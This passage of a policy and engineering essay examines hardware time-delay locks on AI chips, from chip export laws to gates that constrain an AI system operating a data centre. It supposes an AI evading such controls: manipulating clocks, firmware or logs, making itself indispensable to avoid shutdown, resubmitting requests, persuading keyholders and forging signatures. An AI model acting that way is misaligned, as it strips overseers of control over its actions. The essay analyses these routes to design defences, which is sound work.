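The CAIS Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia could still add a gate voluntarily, and Congress could still require one in another law. The clause also comes from an earlier version of the bill, so anyone relying on it should check the final text.

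The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points to another provision, which would have the Commerce Department assess whether chips need further mechanisms that might check what work a chip is doing, slow it down or switch it off. The government could therefore end up studying this kind of gate even though the Act doesn't require one.

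Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, wants to go further. Infobae reports that he plans a bill in 2027, so far only announced, that would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before it connects. This is much closer than the Act to the licensed chips that Petrie designed. The licence requirement would impose a minimum wait if the law also prohibited issuing a licence until, say, 30 days after the application.

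### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has summed up its policy on chips as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It has been less opposed to location checks. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could certainly carry them out, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed the conversation. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible.

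On 30 November 2026 Nvidia adopted some checks of its own. It will visit customers' sites after delivery, limit the types and quantities of chips it sends to other countries, and require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, according to CBS News. The US Commerce Department will be able to use the tracking data in audits. None of these measures stops a chip from working or makes its owner wait.

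Nvidia has also argued that software features "controlled by the user" are not hardware backdoors. That argument covers location software that a customer installs, but not a lock meant to bind the customer, which would be useless if the customer controlled it. Getting Nvidia to build such a lock would therefore take a change of policy or a law, even if the engineering were easy.

### Objections to locks on other people's chips

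**Concentrated power.** Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten replies that governments already regulate factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines similarly, without watching everyone else. Phone and laptop owners wouldn't need a licence. It guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year.

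That answers the worry about surveillance better than the worry about who holds the off-switch. On the off-switch, Astral Codex Ten argues that an unrestricted race could leave one company, or the government that controls it, with far more power than any chip regulator. Plan A aims to spread computing power, and forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies across three to six countries will each have at least a quarter as much as the leader. But Astral Codex Ten concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the restrictions without the measures that share power. This risk is serious because an off-switch would keep working after the promises to share had lapsed. A law could reduce the risk by setting a fixed limit on how long keyholders could postpone work, and by letting developers appeal to a court if a licence was late.

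**Buyers turning to other suppliers.** The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, warns that tracking chips could make American chip companies less competitive. The CAIS Action Fund replies that tracking would help exports, because a government that can't follow chips has to refuse sales to any country where smuggling is likely. It adds that China can't yet make enough chips to meet world demand.

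This reply is much weaker for a lock than for tracking. A customer might accept a location check in exchange for a chip it couldn't otherwise buy, but would worry more about a chip that a foreign government could stop. Giving buyers' own countries a share of the signing keys would make the lock more acceptable. An agreement that covered Chinese chips as well as American ones, as Plan A does, would also help, since every major supplier's chips would then have a lock.

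**Sabotage.** The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that even location mechanisms could give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. The CAIS Action Fund answers that location software would use the attestation already in modern chips, and couldn't alter a chip's performance or see its data. That answer doesn't apply to a time delay, because its purpose is to stop the chip.

An attacker who blocked new licences could halt a country's data centres, and one who stole the signing keys could remove the delay. Petrie's separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a stolen key. With 100 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock only 1% of the fleet, which is tolerable for a delay on computation but not for a delay on access to weights.

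A lock built into new chips does not restrict chips already in use. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, more than the 100,000-chip fleet in the earlier examples. Those chips are probably scattered among many buyers and vary in power, but the estimate shows how large a stock of unlocked chips can become.

If total computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, the older, unlocked chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. That would help slow the most advanced projects, which need more computing power every year. But it wouldn't prevent a training run of a fixed size, because the unlocked chips could still do as much work as before.

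Consumer devices are a smaller problem for now. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could enlist secretly. The largest successful training run on widely separated machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. If production of consumer devices were on track to roughly double from today's level, the plan would tax or limit the devices, or have manufacturers redesign their chips so they couldn't train AI.

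On the earlier estimate, chips with secure locks would become common between 2032 and 2034. If the two governments adopted Plan A in 2029, they would have to wait at least three years for those chips. In the meantime they would have to register the older chips and keep them in buildings where an inspector could cut the power.

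## Binding an AI system that operates the hardware

AI systems are starting to run parts of data centres. *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) describes a Penn State AI agent that times a data centre's power use to suit the weather and electricity prices. Phaidra's vendor page, *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure*, advertises agents that coordinate computing, power, cooling and maintenance, and lists CoreWeave and Nvidia among the companies using them. A time delay may therefore have to constrain the software that runs the machines as well as their owner.

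An AI system that operates the hardware would need a person's help to drill through an enclosure or attach a circuit board to a server's memory. But it can change any setting that an administrator can change from a keyboard, at any hour and on thousands of machines at once. Seals and fines may not deter it, because they rely on an owner's fear of discovery.

The developer may also want the lock to hold. A TPM's clock can't bind a developer that holds the owner's password, but a developer that wants to restrain its own AI system can keep that password on paper in a safe. This weak lock might then hold against the AI system, as long as the system can't install firmware and so gain the platform authorisation, which can also be used to move the clock. If the developer and its AI system are both trying to open the lock, it has to meet all the conditions for binding an owner.

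### Inputs the software can reach

| What the software manages | How it could affect the lock | Design choice that removes the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Server clocks and network time | The wait appears to end early | Dates signed by several outside servers; no command that sets the local clock |
| Cooling | Heat makes some unpowered timers run fast | No unpowered timer in a minimum wait |
| Supply voltage | A dip causes an error in the gate | A separate supply for the gate; sensors that clear the allowance |
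| Power switches | An expiring permission pauses while the machine is off | An allowance that is zero at every power-on |
| Updates | New firmware leaves out the delay | Firmware that also needs the authorisers' signatures |
| Jobs and storage | A training job saves an unencrypted copy of the weights | Training inside an enclave that encrypts every save |
| Logs and alarms | People decide on false information | Separate instruments, and signing devices the software can't reach |

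Petrie's 2025 chip design suits hardware operated by an AI system because it treats everything outside each security block as untrusted. The authoriser's public key is built into the wiring, so nobody can put in a wrong one after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. Each block can also generate its nonces by mixing random numbers from several sources, so that biasing one source doesn't make the nonces predictable.

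Petrie also sketches a block that needs no random numbers. It makes each nonce from its own identity number and a counter, and burns one antifuse per licence to advance the counter. About 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years. But burning an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might disable that supply. The counter would then stop advancing, and an old licence could work again. The block should therefore check that the antifuse has changed before it adds any allowance.

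Under any design, the software can keep the gate shut by cutting the power or failing to pass on a message. That doesn't shorten a minimum wait, but it could interrupt the developer's other work and put people under pressure to make an exception.

### A request to load a stronger model

Suppose an AI system that runs a data centre asks on 1 March to load a stronger model that would take over its job. The 30-day rule applies, and the gate relies on dates signed by five outside servers.

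| Date | What happens | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Training ends and the machines encrypt the weights | Hardware, if training ran in an enclave; otherwise, people who destroy every plaintext copy |
| 1 March | The request names the model's hash, and at least three servers sign the date | Hardware, and the honesty of the servers' operators |
| 2 March | The system asks for the key and the gate refuses | Hardware |
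| 3–28 March | Inspectors test the new model | People |
| 10 March | The system reports an emergency and asks for early release | People, or hardware if the lock has no early release |
| 29 March | The authorisers read the inspectors' report and decide | People |
| 31 March | The gate checks the date, the machine and the authorisers' decision | Hardware |

The inspectors have to run the new model before the gate releases the model's key for general use. They need a small, sealed group of machines that receives the key on the first day, like the one suggested earlier for Anthropic's 14-day rule. The AI system that filed the request should not manage those machines, because it could then influence the tests.

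The last row shows a weakness in the 30-day specification. The gate opens on day 30 unless somebody has cancelled the request, so the model loads even if the inspectors fall behind or nobody reads their report. For a request from an AI system, the gate should instead stay shut until a quorum signs an approval dated after the inspection. If approval requires three of five signatures, lost keys would make it impossible in only 0.008% of years, given the risks assumed earlier.

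### What the time is for

Anthropic tried a much shorter wait with Claude Mythos Preview, described in an April 2026 system card. For 24 hours, company procedure kept the model out of internal tools where it could act on its own, such as coding agents, and let only a small group test it. Staff ran about a dozen kinds of check in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real internal coding requests, and security specialists tested whether the model would try to steal weights or cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed a single combined recommendation before lifting the block.

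The checks found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the model went into internal use. But they missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only later, during monitored use by staff. Anthropic says that many of the worst behaviours are rare, so finding them takes many test sessions. It adds that a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of ordinary use, and that a one-day limit led them to focus on the most blatant failures. The company still thought the exercise worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

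More time would help inspectors catch rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, and inspectors can examine 1,000 sessions a day. Their chance of seeing it at least once is 9.5% after one day, 75% after 14 days and 95% after 30 days. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the inspectors recognise the behaviour. A longer wait won't reveal behaviour that occurs only in month-long projects that nobody simulates.

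### A system that simply waits

A developer that has to wait a month loses sales and perhaps its lead over rivals, but an AI system may lose nothing by waiting. It could behave well for 30 days and load the model on the 31st. If nobody inspects anything during the delay, the lock only postpones the loading.

The wait takes away an AI system's advantage of speed. If staff usually notice within ten days when a system starts acting against its developer, a 30-day wait would usually leave them at least 20 days to stop the stronger model from loading. This works only if staff monitor the system and have the power to refuse the load.

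Suppose that, with a 30-day wait, there is a 90% chance that somebody carries out the inspection, a 95% chance that it finds a real problem, and an 80% chance that the authorisers then refuse. The overall chance of stopping a dangerous model is 68%. Doubling the wait to 60 days raises the chance of finding the problem to 99.8%, but raises the overall chance only to 72%. Keeping the wait at 30 days and raising the chance of refusal to 95% brings the overall chance to 81%.

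Refusing an AI system's request may be difficult if the data centre depends on that system. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical study of when people can shut an AI system down, points out that even a system that obeys every shutdown instruction can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Even an attentive person may reasonably decide that switching it off would do too much damage. The same applies on day 30 if the old system can no longer cope and nobody else knows how to run the cooling. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, suggests that AI control could replace human tasks where skilled staff are unavailable. Refusing would be hardest at these sites. A developer could keep refusal realistic by regularly running the site for a day with people and simpler software.

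The AI system may also have a reason to influence the decision. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers some outcome it expects while running to some outcome it expects after shutdown, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences and doesn't care whether anybody has manipulated the button. By analogy, an agent that preferred the stronger model to be running would try to secure the authorisers' approval. The theorem doesn't show that real systems meet its conditions, and a system trained to care about manipulation would fail one of them.

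An AI system can also submit requests repeatedly until one is wrongly approved. If the authorisers have a 5% chance of wrongly approving each request, independently of the others, and the system files one every month, the chance of at least one wrongful approval in a year is 46%. A rule against resubmitting the same model wouldn't help, because a trivial change to the weights changes their hash. The limit has to apply to the requester. Allowing each requester two requests a year, for example, would lower the risk to just under 10%.

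### Permission that has to be renewed

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes hardware that makes waiting a disadvantage for the AI system. The simplest version, "mortal AI", is a program with a built-in expiry date, which the hardware enforces with its own clock. Another version, "crypto drip", uses a chip that needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep operating. A regulator could issue the tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. If the tokens also expired quickly, the regulator could shut the project down by issuing no more. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, which die if they escape from the laboratory.

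A designer can combine these expiries with the 30-day minimum wait. The stronger model might wait 30 days for its first permission and then need a new one every week. The inspectors could keep studying it in ordinary use, where Anthropic found the behaviour that its 24-hour check had missed. If they found a problem, the authorisers would only have to stop signing. The main risk is that renewal becomes routine and the authorisers sign without reading the evidence, which would provide no more protection than an automatic timer.

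Tegmark and Omohundro want mathematical proof that such hardware follows its rules. An AI system could write the code and the proof, but people would write the rules, and a separate, simple program would check the proof. A proof checker can be as short as 300 lines, so people could understand it even if they couldn't follow the proof. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could prove existing code correct in 96% of test cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When it also had to write the code, it succeeded in 27% to 82% of cases, depending on the programming language. These figures are a year old, and the success rates are probably higher now.

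Critics doubt that proofs can guarantee anything about physical machines. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool that could guarantee that the landing software was free of certain kinds of internal fault, but the guarantee didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. The essay also raises the problem of knowing whether a given machine is the one the proof describes, and concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that even a small AI model is far too large for today's methods to verify. If a proof uses a simplified model of the world, people still have to judge whether that model is accurate.

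These criticisms are strongest against Tegmark and Omohundro's more ambitious proposals, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful. A comment published with *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* objects that related proposals cover narrower things, including hardware with a time limit. A rule such as "release nothing before this date without these signatures" is easy to state precisely, and El-Hadedy's prototype gate already has a computer-checked proof of a similar rule. Such a proof doesn't establish that the physical machine matches the design, so a lock still needs the seals, scans and random inspections described earlier. Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs of tamper detection as an unsolved problem.

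### Persuading the keyholders

Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that AI could win people over by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and that giving a small group great power makes it a target. Keyholders are such a group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people.

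Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated. AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

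AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours training against it.

The participants were members of the public discussing policy, so the results don't show how often AI could talk a trained keyholder into signing. But a small increase in each keyholder's risk of signing wrongly can greatly increase the risk that a quorum does. With the 5% yearly risk assumed earlier for each of five keyholders, the chance of three wrongful signatures was 0.12%. If persuasion raised each keyholder's risk to 15%, that chance would be 2.7%, about 23 times as high, even if the keyholders still erred independently.

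A short form and a slow reply would remove the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but AI would still be as persuasive as a coached champion. It is safer to give the AI system no way to argue with keyholders. Its request would contain only the model's hash, the machine and the date, and the keyholders would hear the case for and against from people. Inspectors have to read what the new model writes, so they should not hold keys and should set the pass marks for their tests before the wait begins. A veto period gives others time to object if the keyholders are persuaded anyway.

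### Finding a flaw in the signatures

An AI system that could forge the authorisers' signatures wouldn't need to persuade them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme then under consideration as a US standard. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team including Leiden researchers designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers.

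HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it did not specialise in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised on organising the work. The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys and halves their effective length. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, nobody had deployed HAWK, and the method doesn't affect the other candidates for the standard.

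A lock that used the small version of HAWK would have been open to forgery. A 30-day delay, meant to give inspectors time to study a model, also gives an AI system time to study the lock, and it is 12 times as long as Claude needed. If the system schedules the data centre's jobs, it may also have plenty of spare computing power.

The gate can require each authoriser to sign with two unrelated algorithms, one long established and one designed to resist quantum computers, so that an attacker has to break both. The designer should also choose keys that would stay safe if an attack halved their strength in bits. Such an attack would reduce the work of breaking a scheme from 2<sup>256</sup> operations to 2<sup>128</sup>, which is still safe, or from 2<sup>128</sup> to 2<sup>64</sup>, which a government might manage.

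Checking such a discovery can take longer than making it. Claude took about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used encryption method, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Suppose the AI system reports a flaw in the gate's signatures on day 5 and offers new firmware to fix it. The authorisers might not know by day 30 whether the flaw is real. The freeze on releases described earlier would have to last until they knew, and someone other than the AI system should write the fix.
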